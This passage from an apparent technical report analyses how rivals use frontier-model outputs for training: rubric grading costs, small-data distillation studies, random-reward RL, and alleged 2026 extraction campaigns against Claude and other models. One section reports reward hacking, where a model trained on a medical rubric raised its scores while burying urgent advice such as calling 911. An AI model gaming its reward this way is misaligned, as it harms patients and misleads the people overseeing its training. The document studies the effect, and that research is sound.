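at a cost of about $0.0009 each, or a little under a tenth of a cent. (If the $12 includes the validation tests, the price is slightly lower.) Autorubric makes a separate call for every criterion, and each prompt had 7.44 criteria on average. That comes to about 95,000 calls, at roughly an eightieth of a cent per call. Taori and colleagues paid about ten times as much for each example in Alpaca as Rao and Callison-Burch paid for each graded answer.

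The model's average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 and 0.698 in the next two. On the 81 validation prompts, its score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. Rao and Callison-Burch reported the result from step 25, the best of ten checkpoints on those same prompts. They acknowledge that choosing the checkpoint this way exaggerates the gain.

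They then generated new answers with the original model and the step-25 version, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini grade them. The gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The step-25 version did better on 25 prompts, worse on 18 and the same on 38. Because both the answers and the grader had changed, the test can't show whether the model had adapted to Gemini's preferences. The gains were also not statistically significant on IFEval, an instruction-following test scored by a program.

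The late collapse may have come from a problem in the training itself, since the model's answers also became more uniform over the run. The model doesn't appear to have been exploiting its grader, because the scores Gemini gave were falling. The cost estimate is still useful. At the same price, grading 460,800 answers would cost about $430, or more if they were longer, so grading fees are unlikely to stop a company that can afford the training.

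### DR Tulu's changing rubrics

Some rival developers need a frontier model to keep writing new grading criteria during training, as well as to apply them. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long research reports with citations. They argue that a fixed rubric can't anticipate everything such a report might contain, and that a model may learn to exploit the rubric's gaps.

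Before training, GPT-4.1 writes permanent criteria for each question, using documents from a web search (for some questions, the researchers took existing rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues). At every training step, the model being trained writes several reports. GPT-4.1 reads these reports, their search results and the existing criteria, then proposes new criteria. Some reward useful information in one of the reports, and others penalize bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini scores each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.

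The system drops any new criterion on which every report gets the same score, then keeps the remaining criteria with the widest spread of scores. It does this because GRPO learns from differences between the rewards in a group. In the earlier example, all four answers had clear names, so that criterion added 0.2 to every reward and had no effect on the advantages. Dropping it would have saved four verdicts and produced the same update.

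Shao and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, which averaged 31.9 on four research benchmarks when equipped with their search tools. SFT on 16,000 trajectories written by GPT-5 added 22.0 points, bringing the average to 53.9, and reinforcement learning added another 11.7, bringing it to 65.6. OpenAI's Deep Research product averaged 64.9, although it was tested on only 100 questions for two of the four benchmarks because it was expensive to run. SFT took 136 GPU hours, while the final reinforcement learning run took 27,000, nearly 200 times as many. The order of training matters when comparing the two gains, because reinforcement learning started from a model that had already learned to search from GPT-5's trajectories. The 11.7 points also reflect all of the reinforcement learning, including separate rewards for format, searching and citations, so the changing rubrics may account for only part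 of them.

OpenAI's models wrote the demonstrations and the new criteria and graded the training answers. GPT-4.1 is also the standard grader for HealthBench, one of the four benchmarks. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning what these models tend to score highly, although people wrote or checked the criteria in all four benchmarks.

DR Tulu's best-known cost figure is $0.0019 per question, compared with about $1.80 for OpenAI's Deep Research. This figure covers running the finished model, but not the 27,000 GPU hours or the calls to OpenAI's models during training. Rubric writing probably accounts for a large part of those calls, because GPT-4.1 has to process groups of long reports along with their search results. On the 16 GPUs that Shao and colleagues used for most runs, 27,000 GPU hours would take about ten weeks. A developer using this method would depend on OpenAI throughout,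 whereas Shen and colleagues' rubrics were complete before training began.

### When a higher reward means worse answers

A model can also raise its reward by exploiting the way a rubric adds up points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a bad case of this in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps with ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the grader, then used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score the model on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of points earned under the detailed criteria for each conversation, the same kind of score that training rewarded. Appropriateness uses separate criteria, agreed by physicians, to check whether the answer gets the main decision right for that patient.

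Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. It also made the answers about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text. In another case, the advice to call 911 appeared only after 2,165 characters. In two other tests, which used no rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's medical answers to the trained model's 66 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna did so 94 per cent of the time.

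With a sum of points, the average reward is

Σ wᵢ pᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that an answer meets criterion i. If two criteria have the same weight, a reminder to drink water earns as much as the right decision about emergency care, and it is much easier to learn. The researchers checked this before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, which is about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

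They then varied the training method:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

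Cutting the answers by 42 per cent barely helped, so length alone wasn't the cause. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness only when the model had almost stopped learning. Grouping the criteria helped more. Suppose a group gives equal weight to an urgent referral, advice on fluids and a list of warning signs. An answer that leaves out only the referral earns two thirds of the points if they are added up, but none under the all-or-nothing rule. The researchers also recommend giving each group a failure clause, which cancels its points if the answer does something harmful such as delaying urgent care.

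Even this version left appropriateness more than 17 points below the untrained model's. It still adds the groups' scores together, so a model can offset a failure in one group by doing well in another. The trained model's answers were also still about three times as long as before training. The single overall score did about as well, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that one rating for the whole rubric works better than separate verdicts.

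The problem doesn't affect every subject. Appropriateness rose by 16 points in creative and other writing. In science, the two judges that saw no rubric disagreed completely about which model was better. The medical results also come from model judges, not clinicians.

A frontier grader might detect some of the buried advice that Doubao-mini missed. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the Doubao family passed the trained model's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not. But the study did not include a model trained with a stronger grader. Even an accurate grader would award points for an unnecessary reminder if the rubric listed it, so a developer that pays for a better grader without fixing the rubric could get the same long answers.

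### A grader with 1.7 billion parameters

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a grader can be. The smallest models judged poorly when they had to write their verdicts. On science answers, Qwen3-1.7B's written verdicts scored 0.443 for agreement with GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights met and unmet criteria equally.

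Xie and colleagues got much better verdicts from the same model by reading its internal state, the long list of numbers a language model converts text into before predicting the next word. They left the model unchanged and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict GPT-4o's verdict from those numbers. Agreement with GPT-4o rose to 0.835. The numbers evidently indicated whether an answer met a criterion much more reliably than the model's written output did.

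They then used probes of several sizes as graders while training Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions. GPT-4o graded the finished models. The agreement figures below come from similar probes trained on a larger set of labels:

| Grader during training | Agreement with GPT-4o | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
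| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe produced a better model than training with written verdicts from a grader nearly five times its size, and grading took less than a tenth of the time. The whole run only shortened from about eleven hours to nine, because much of the grading happens in parallel with other work.

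Probes that agreed more often with GPT-4o did not reliably train better models. The 8-billion-parameter probe agreed most often and gave the worst result. Xie and colleagues suspect that the larger probes gave too many answers nearly full marks. If four answers score 0.98 or 0.99, GRPO has little basis for distinguishing them, and dividing by the scores' tiny standard deviation can magnify small errors. A follower should therefore choose a grader by the model it produces as well as by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers.

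The study doesn't include a run with GPT-4o grading every answer live, so the probe could still be a worse grader than GPT-4o. The final scores also came from GPT-4o, which favours a probe trained on its verdicts. But other tests support a real improvement. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 33.5 to 38.8 per cent, and in a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the trained model's answer 72 times out of 100.

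### Live grading and stored verdicts

Xie and colleagues fitted the probe they used in training to GPT-4o's verdicts on only 500 answers. The verdicts contained 3,766 separate labels and cost about $2.43. The researchers could then reuse the probe in later runs without calling GPT-4o again.

At the same price of about half a cent per answer, having GPT-4o grade 460,800 answers live would cost around $2,240. The relative saving is large, but a company that trains its own models could afford either sum. Independence from the provider is probably more valuable, because a follower with a probe could finish its training run even if OpenAI closed its account.

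Buying verdicts and storing them for later use is also harder to detect than live grading. Rao and Callison-Burch's short run made about 95,000 calls, and each prompt was sent again on every pass with eight new answers. Xie and colleagues only needed to collect verdicts once, on 500 answers.

However, a fixed scoring model becomes less reliable as the answers change. When Xie and colleagues added answers by two unfamiliar models to their test set, the 1.7-billion-parameter probe's agreement with GPT-4o fell from 0.835 to 0.741. A probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical ones, while one trained on medicine scored 0.782. SWE-Gym's learned verifier had a similar weakness. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the model being trained increasingly produces answers that the scoring model overrates. Zeng and colleagues suspected this problem in their own learned scores.

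A follower can limit the problem by occasionally buying the frontier model's verdicts on a few hundred of its own model's latest answers and retraining the probe, instead of using the frontier model at every step. It could also collect new labels from a large open-weight model, though Xie and colleagues did not test a probe trained on such labels.

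## How few frontier outputs suffice: experiments with a thousand examples or fewer

Xie and colleagues needed verdicts on only 500 answers to fit their probe. Other groups have fine-tuned whole models on sets of about that size and reported large gains. If a thousand examples are enough, a provider is unlikely to recognize a rival developer by its volume of requests. But some of these sets took far more frontier output to assemble than they contained, and a good part of the gains seems to have come from the base model.

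### LIMA's thousand human examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 600 from the websites Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from a research dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They chose this material as an alternative to distilling another model.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA or rated the two answers equal in 43 per cent of the comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 per cent of those with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. LIMA also did better than a 65-billion-parameter copy of Alpaca, so 1,000 careful human examples produced a better model here than 52,000 from text-davinci-003. These ratings are limited because crowd workers may reward an answer's style, as Gudibande and colleagues pointed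 out.

In a smaller experiment, filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality raised ChatGPT's rating of the trained model by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding more examples had rapidly diminishing returns unless the prompts also became more varied. To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use.

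### Choosing s1's thousand traces

Two years later, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried the same number of examples on mathematical reasoning, which most developers thought needed much more data. The researchers collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. After removing badly formatted examples, they had two Qwen models attempt the remaining questions and dropped any that either model got right, which left 24,496. They drew the final set from 50 subjects, favouring questions with long traces.

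They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set and, for comparison, on other selections from the same pool:

| Training data | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly across subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| The selected 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
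| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The model trained on the selected set solved 15, the one trained on random examples 11 and the one trained on the full set 16. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the full and selected sets runs from 13 percentage points in favour of the selected set to 20 in favour of the full set, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial benefit from more data. On MATH-500, even a random thousand examples gave about three quarters of the gain.

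The better-known AIME score for s1 is 56.7 per cent. To get it, Muennighoff and colleagues stopped the model from ending its reasoning and appended the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work. The extra gain came from longer reasoning, without more training data.

Training took 7 GPU hours on the selected set, compared with 394 on the full one, but the selection didn't reduce the amount of frontier output used, because Gemini had already written all 59,000 traces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also graded the two Qwen models' attempts at the more than 50,000 questions left after the first filter, which comes to over 100,000 verdicts. A developer repeating the work could find the hard questions first and get traces only for those, but it would still need about 24,000 traces to choose the long ones as s1 did.

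Claude judged only 53.6 per cent of the selected solutions correct, which fits the earlier finding that student models learn a good deal from traces with wrong answers.

### LIMO and the importance of the base model

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 mathematics problems. They chose these from tens of millions by discarding those that a small Qwen model could solve, then having stronger models, including R1, attempt the rest several times to find the hardest. The solutions came from people, R1 and Qwen models. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5 to 57.1 per cent. This result is not directly comparable with that of s1, because the s1 group tested the same starting model differently and got 26.7 per cent.

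In the most informative control, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0 per cent on AIME 2024, 47 points below the newer model, and 60.4 per cent on MATH-500, where the newer model scored 94.8. Because the examples were identical, the gap on AIME must come from differences between the models that existed before this training. Alibaba had pretrained the newer model on better mathematical and programming data.

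The quality of the examples mattered too. A model trained on the best-organized solutions to a fixed set of 500 problems scored about 15 points higher on AIME than one trained on the worst. When R1 wrote the solutions, replacing easy problems with old AIME problems added 16 points, though practice on the same competition presumably helped.

Ye and colleagues also report that LIMO beat a model trained on the 114,000 examples of OpenThoughts' first large dataset, averaging 72.8 per cent on ten benchmarks compared with 58.3. That comparison looks less secure, because their OpenThoughts model scored 80.6 on MATH-500, while Muennighoff and colleagues list 93.0 for Bespoke Labs' model of the same size, trained on 17,000 examples distilled from R1. Unsuitable training settings may have lowered the OpenThoughts model's scores.

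### LIMI's 78 agent runs

The smallest set of demonstrations, from *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), had only 78 examples, but they were long. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on software and research tasks until each one succeeded. Sixty of the tasks came from real work, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from code changes on GitHub. The average run had 42,400 tokens, for a total of about 3.3 million, more than four times as many as in LIMA's thousand examples. That total excludes any failed runs before a success.

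Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter open-weight model, on these runs. Its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, rose from 45.1 to 73.5 per cent. Training GLM-4.5 on 10,000 runs from another dataset instead gave 47.8 per cent. The researchers advertise the 25.7-point difference between the two fine-tuned versions as a 53.7 per cent improvement, which is a relative figure. A small dataset can also make the model worse. Training on 260 runs from a third dataset lowered the score from 45.1 to 29.2 per cent.

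The gains on other tests were much smaller. The training runs and AgencyBench both used a command-line program called SII CLI. On seven other scores for coding and tool use, GLM-4.5's average rose after training from 48.7 to about 50 without SII CLI, and from 42.1 (a simple average of the published scores) to 45.6 with it. The untrained model evidently handled SII CLI badly, and much of what it learned from GPT-5 may have been how to use it. This would still be valuable to a company selling an agent that runs in SII CLI, but it is much less than a general improvement in the model's abilities.

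### Training on a single problem

Muennighoff et al. and Ye et al. explain their results much as LIMA's developers did, by saying that the model saw a great deal of reasoning in pretraining and that a few good examples prompt it to use what it learned. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which revisits the s1 experiment, also describes this reasoning ability as latent in the pretrained weights.

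One way to test this is to train a model on so little information that it could hardly learn anything new. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem in each run. Training on the best problem raised the model's MATH-500 score from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, the same score as training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it.

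Another problem did almost as well. It states that wind pressure on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed:

P = kAV³

At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, so k is 1/256. For 32 pounds on 4 square feet, V³ must be 2,048 and V is about 12.7. The answer key gives 12.8, which is slightly wrong. The untrained model gave 12.7 in more than half of its attempts, so it could already apply the method. In every training step, it made 1,024 attempts at this problem, and a program rewarded those that matched the key, with no frontier model involved in the scoring.

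Much of the gain came from learning to finish answers in the required format. Before training, only 60 per cent of the model's MATH-500 responses put an answer in the required box, and some repeated a word until they reached the length limit. Rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, raised the score to 65.0, accounting for 29 of the 37.6 points gained. For the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, putting the sail problem and its solution in the prompt raised the score from 51.0 to 75.4 without any training, while reinforcement learning raised it to 79.2. In a critique of such experiments, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat this kind of prompting before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

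Other models gained much less. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average on six benchmarks rose from 17.5 to 19.0, and training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 19.8. A Qwen model that Alibaba had already fine-tuned for mathematics rose from 35.6 to 37.1. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) nevertheless reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve answers in physics, chemistry and biology.

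### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed even the one correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including one that gave each attempt a 1 or a 0 at random. The model started at 49.4 per cent on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match the model's own majority | 27.1 |
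| Chosen wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models tested, correct rewards clearly outperformed the others for Qwen too. The other rewards changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

A random reward carries no information about which answer is right, but training on it can still reinforce what the model already tends to do. In the revised version of their paper, Shao, Li and colleagues attribute this to clipping, the limit that GRPO puts on how far an update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent either way. A token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06 before the limit applies. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, and since no probability can exceed 1, the limit can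 restrain only its fall. Over many random updates, this difference tends to make common choices more common.

One of this model's habits is to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. It was right 60.9 per cent of the time when it did this and 28.0 per cent when it didn't. The share of answers with code rose from 65 to over 90 per cent in training. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, a share of 90 per cent would give

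0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0 = 57.6

which accounts for about 8 of the 21 points. Even if every answer had used code, the gain would have been 11.5 points, so something else must have changed as well.

Memorized test questions are another possible cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500's problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorized answers. The review also cites work that finds the clipping effect too small to matter and reports gains in some models outside the Qwen family, and it treats the question as open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that rewording the prompt can substantially change the starting scores of Qwen's mathematics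 models.

The prompt also affects training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem.

### Crediting the teacher or the grader

If random rewards can produce 21 of the 29 points, only the other eight show what correct rewards added for this model and test. A follower that sees a large gain after training a Qwen model with GPT or Gemini as the grader should therefore repeat the run with random scores, or with points for format alone, and credit the grader with the difference. It should also try a different model family and a test newer than the base model. The random-reward results concern mathematics, so one cannot simply subtract them from the gains in medicine or research reports described earlier,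 but many of those experiments also used Qwen models.

The equivalent control for the teacher's contribution is to train on traces from a free model. In Guha and colleagues' comparison, R1's traces trained s1's students at least as well as Gemini's did, so the gain depended little on Gemini in particular. A follower still needs traces from some source. The control also does not account for any frontier outputs in Qwen's pretraining data, which may have supplied some of the ability that a thousand examples later brought out.

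### Why developers still build larger sets

Small sets have not replaced large ones, because scores keep rising with more data. Muennighoff and colleagues list results on AIME 2024 for several models of the same size:

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| s1, without the added "Wait" | 1,000 | 50.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek's distilled R1 model | 800,000 | 72.6 |

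The last two both learned from R1, and the one with 47 times as many examples scored 9.3 points higher, or about 1.7 points per doubling. That is close to the 1.8 points per doubling in Yang, Tao and colleagues' 2026 comparison of training sets for command-line agents, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because the test has 30 problems and the training recipes differ. Sky-T1 used 17 times as much data as s1 and scored lower, so a larger set does not help if its teacher or selection is poor. A large set can also make up for a smaller model. OpenThoughts' 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.2 million solutions, scored 69 per cent on the same test.

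Newer tests give mixed evidence on whether the gains from small training sets are real. Reinforcement learning on the sail problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 28.2 points on MATH-500 but by only 4.1 on AIME 2025, to 10.8 per cent. Training on all 1,209 problems raised the AIME 2025 score by 7.9 points. LIMO's score on a 2024 Chinese school competition rose from 27.3 to 75.4 per cent, although none of its training problems were in Chinese. Long reasoning traces therefore seem to teach a habit that carries over to other problems, while some of the gain from one-example training is specific to an old benchmark.

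### Information in a trace, a verdict and a score

A frontier model's outputs also differ in how much each one can tell a follower's model. If the student gives a token the probability p, seeing that token in a training example supplies

−log₂ p bits

of information. A token the student expected with probability 0.99 supplies about 0.015 bits, and one it gave even odds supplies a full bit. The loss in supervised fine-tuning is the average of this same quantity, apart from a constant factor.

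A reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens gives the student 5,000 separate targets. If each token supplies half a bit on average, which is only a guess, the trace carries 2,500 bits. A verdict on two answers carries at most one bit, and less if the follower could have predicted it. GPT-4o preferred the larger Qwen model's response in 80.5 per cent of Geng and colleagues' pairs, so someone who knew which model wrote each response would have learned about 0.7 bits per verdict on average. A rating from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and yes-or-no decisions on a rubric carry at most one bit per criterion.

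A grader can make up for this by giving many ratings. A run like Gunjal and colleagues' uses 460,800 ratings, which at 3.3 bits each carry at most 1.5 million bits, about as much as 600 such traces.

A trace contains more bits than a verdict, which records only which answer is better. But training on the trace doesn't always improve a model more, because many of its bits only reflect a choice between two equally good phrasings.

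### How many outputs each use needs

The table gives roughly how many outputs each use takes. "Measured" means a project trained or tested models with about that many outputs, and "estimated" means the figure comes from arithmetic. Some teachers had downloadable weights, and the low figures assume a strong base model. Stored examples can also train a follower's next model, but they will probably help less if that model already does what they demonstrate.

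| Use | Outputs needed | Basis | Needed again for each new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that teach a chatbot's style | 1,000 | Measured: LIMA, with mostly human answers | No |
| Reasoning traces, for a large first gain | 1,000, chosen from tens of thousands | Measured: s1 | No |
| Reasoning traces, for the best results | About 1 million | Measured: OpenThoughts and DeepSeek | No |
| Agent runs | 100 to 100,000 | Measured: 78 in LIMI, 155,144 in CoderForge | No |
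| Preference verdicts | 100,000 or more | Measured: Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 | Partly, since verdicts on the new model's own answers work better |
| Tasks with tests | 10,000 to 100,000 | Measured: SWE-smith and AceCoder | Only when the model outgrows them, as each task serves many attempts |
| Rubrics | 1,000 to 10,000 | Measured: 4,000 requests in Shen and colleagues' study | Only when the model outgrows them |
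| Live grades | 10,000 to 1 million answers per run | Measured for 12,800 answers, at a cost of $12; estimated for longer runs | Yes |
| Verdicts to train the follower's own grader | About 1,000 answers | Measured: 500 in Xie and colleagues' study | Partly, as the new model's answers change |
| Comparing ten versions of a model | 10,000 judge calls | Estimated from Arena-Hard's 500 prompts | Yes |

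## The campaigns reported by American laboratories and agencies in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. In September, Anthropic published a second report that covered four more companies, including SenseTime, and gave much higher numbers. It counts "exchanges", presumably meaning a request to Claude and the reply:

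| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | | 400,000 in 20 days |

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the first three campaigns had lasted from weeks to months. The February and September counts therefore don't give comparable rates. What a follower could gain from a given number of exchanges also depends on how it used them.

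### What the companies used Claude for

Several companies wanted Claude's reasoning as training text. DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and had it write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to it. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. Alibaba ran by far the largest campaign and had Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 write out their reasoning before answering. According to Anthropic, Alibaba turned the transcripts into examples for supervised fine-tuning and used them for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

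DeepSeek also had Claude answer politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents, in ways Chinese censors would accept. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from such topics.

Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted demonstrations of agent work. The exchanges in Moonshot's February total covered tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. MiniMax concentrated on coding agents. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

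By September, Anthropic was also accusing Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi instead saved sessions between its customers and its MiMo models, then replayed them through Claude.

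DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi used Claude as a judge. DeepSeek had it score answers against rubrics, so that, according to Anthropic, Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Zhipu used it to judge model outputs and to score and filter training data. In one cybersecurity project, Zhipu collected answers from another American company's model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. Zhipu may also have used Claude's judgments to choose between versions of its GLM models, but Anthropic doesn't mention this.

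The February report also describes rivals generating tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, without naming the companies or giving a count for each. According to the September report, Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, Xiaomi had it rebuild the software environments behind recorded coding sessions, and Alibaba used it to help develop reinforcement learning environments.

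Zhipu's campaign also shows why the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much training data a company obtained. The campaign involved more than three million exchanges over ten days in June. In most of them, Claude cleaned up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected, so a single training example could account for several exchanges.

OpenAI and Google also reported campaigns against their models in February. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. On 30 September, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra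 Capabilities* (2026) says that more than 15,000 users were involved in the related activity and that OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

### The joint advisory

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's reports, and the sixth is StepFun. The agencies list what each company was trying to improve:

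| Company | Period | Skills and training methods |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Legal work, writing, question answering, agents, SFT |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Software engineering, mathematics, SFT, RL |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service, images and characters, SFT, RL |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning, software engineering, SFT, RL |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding, agents |
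| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Reasoning |

The last row comes from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), which names GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as Z.AI's sources. The agencies also say that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

These lists are hard to interpret because they mix skills with training methods. An entry such as "RL" could mean that an American model graded answers, wrote tasks or helped with the code. Some entries also don't belong in an account of covert extraction. Moonshot's sources include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with downloadable weights under a permissive licence. MiniMax reportedly used Claude Code for software development, which may have broken Anthropic's access rules but is not distillation.

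The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company can collect a lot of text and gain little from it, and the advisory doesn't estimate how much worse any of the models would have been without outputs from American models, or with outputs from an open-weight teacher instead.

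In an April White House memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) adds that, in his view, the copies lack the originals' full capabilities.

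The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. They do not estimate that cost. People had questioned the figure since R1's release, partly because it might cover little more than training the nearly finished model, as McConnon and Nicoud recount in *DeepSeek goes global, AI goes local*.

### Source models newer than R1

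The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly "GPT-4 Mini", if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini, existed by then. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after the period the agencies give.

The agencies don't explain this. They may be counting later versions under the original names, since DeepSeek kept updating V3 and released V3.2 late in 2025. That would explain most of the list, although DeepSeek's main update to R1 came out in May 2025, before GPT-5. The agencies may also have combined everything they knew about DeepSeek's use of American models and attributed it to the company's two best-known products.

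Either way, the list is weak evidence that distillation produced the original R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not write the kind of long reasoning traces that made R1 distinctive. OpenAI's o1 did, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's reasoning when R1 came out, but o1 is not on the list.

### Nathan Lambert's sceptical reading

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, responded to the February accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He considers Anthropic's concern fair but doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training.

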